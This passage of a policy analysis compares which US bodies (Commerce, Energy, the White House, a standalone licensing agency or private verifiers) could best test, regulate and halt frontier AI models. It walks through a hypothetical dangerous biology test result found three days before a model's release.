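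Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of frontier developers' safety practices by independent private auditors, Wilf-Townsend notes, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. An audit of safety practices checks whether a company does what it promised, so a company could pass even if its newest model is dangerous. The value of an audit will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

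### The tasks compared

The table rates five homes for each of the six tasks and shows the quality that mattered most to each rating. The ratings assume that Congress funds each body properly and gives it the powers its sponsors wanted. They are judgments, and several could reasonably move up or down a grade.

| Task | Commerce | Energy | White House | Standalone licensing agency | Third-party verifiers |
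|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring models | Good: expertise, from testers already in place | Good: expertise, especially on secret weapons data | Poor: expertise, with no laboratory | Fair: expertise, which it would have to recruit | Good or poor: capture, depending on who pays |
| Setting standards | Good: expertise, from NIST | Fair: expertise, narrow outside science and weapons | Poor: independence, as standards could change with each President | Good: independence from departments that promote AI | Fair: capture, if they favour clients |
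| Deciding on release or a halt | Fair: capture, from its export mission | Fair: capture, as a partner of developers | Poor: independence | Good: separation, though no insulation | Unsuitable: must leave the decision to government |
| Enforcing rules | Fair: capture | Fair: expertise, with little practice at policing software companies | Poor: independence | Good: separation | Unsuitable, except for reporting breaches |
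| Advising leaders | Fair: access, through the Secretary | Fair: access, through the Secretary | Good: access | Fair: access, if the President is interested | Poor: access |
| Negotiating and verifying agreements | Fair: capture, from trade interests | Good at verifying: expertise | Good at negotiating: access | Fair: expertise, but little standing abroad | Poor: access |

The comparison is closest for the halt decision. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the President could dismiss the head of a standalone agency as easily as a Commerce official. The agency would still have the advantage of having no exports to promote and no cabinet secretary who could quietly overrule it. But a hostile President could change its course by filling a few top posts, as Reagan did with ACDA. A small agency that deals only with AI developers might also come to share their views. The standalone agency therefore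 rates only slightly better than Commerce, and the two would rate equally if Congress required the Commerce Secretary to publish the testers' findings before acting on them.

Another difficulty with enforcement by Commerce is that developers might share fewer unreleased models with a testing centre that could fine them. A legal right of access like Europe's would partly solve this. So would putting testers and enforcers in separate offices, which is easier for a large department than for a new agency with a small staff.

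The Energy Department's good rating on verification reflects decades of work at its laboratories on detecting nuclear tests and inspecting warheads. Few other offices have people with experience in proving something to a suspicious foreign government without giving away a secret. But the laboratory directors helped weaken Carter's plans for a test ban in 1978. If the department's scientists came to depend on frontier models for their own research, they might resist an agreement that limited those models.

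The White House does well at advising because it is closest to the President, but the quality of its advice is limited by the measurements it gets from elsewhere.

### A dangerous result three days before a release

Suppose a tester finds on Tuesday that a new model helps novices grow a dangerous virus far better than any earlier model. The developer plans to release the model on Friday.

At present, a government tester at NIST could report a finding to the developer and to the institute's head, who might take it to the Commerce Secretary or the White House. None of them has a general power to stop an American release. The Secretary could ask for a delay or restrict access by foreigners, a step that took Anthropic's models off the market for everyone in June. Obernolte's CAISI bill would make the tester's office more secure but would probably leave the rest of this arrangement unchanged.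 Another House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluator would already be working inside the company. If the government's safety standards covered help with viruses, the model would fail them and the developer could not release it. If they didn't, the developer could release it unless the Commerce Secretary blocked it by Friday. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a private verifier would report to the licensing office, and the model would stay unreleased until officials approved it. So if officials were slow or distracted, a model with a danger nobody had foreseen could be released under SAFE but not under MONITOR. But under MONITOR, slow officials would hold back harmless models too.

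The Energy Department bill bars deployment by developers who refuse to take part in the testing programme. A developer that took every test and handed over everything the department asked for would comply, however bad the results. The programme's staff could report the results to the developer and to Congress, but to stop deployment, someone would have to persuade the company to wait or find another law to use.

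If the authority sat in the White House, the finding could reach the chief of staff within an hour, who could call the company's chief executive. A company that wanted the President's goodwill would probably delay the release. If the President's advisers wanted the release, though, they might let it go ahead without telling anyone about the finding.

A standalone licensing agency could itself refuse the licence. If five commissioners had to vote, they might not do so by Friday, but the developer could not release the model in the meantime. The President could dismiss commissioners who refused to approve it, but he would have to do so openly, and they could tell Congress why.

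With a private verifier, much would depend on the contract. If the verifier reported only to the developer, the government might never learn of the finding, and a verifier that wanted to be hired again might play it down. Accreditation rules could require a report to CAISI within a day, so that officials would know of the finding and any refusal to act would at least leave a record.

European officials would be unlikely to complete a formal procedure in three days. The Commission could open one and later order the model's withdrawal. That would work if the developer ran the model on its own computers, but not if it had published the weights, because people would already have copies.

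The American state laws would do even less before Friday. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers actual harm, stolen weights and loss of control, so a worrying test result doesn't count. The developer would have to follow its own safety plan and publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it did not. In Illinois, an auditor might find the result months later.

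More time would help in every case. The World Internet Conference report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting the thresholds in advance, and keeping a way to roll a model back. Belfield's proposed notice before a training run would also let testers prepare during training, months before anyone announces a release date.
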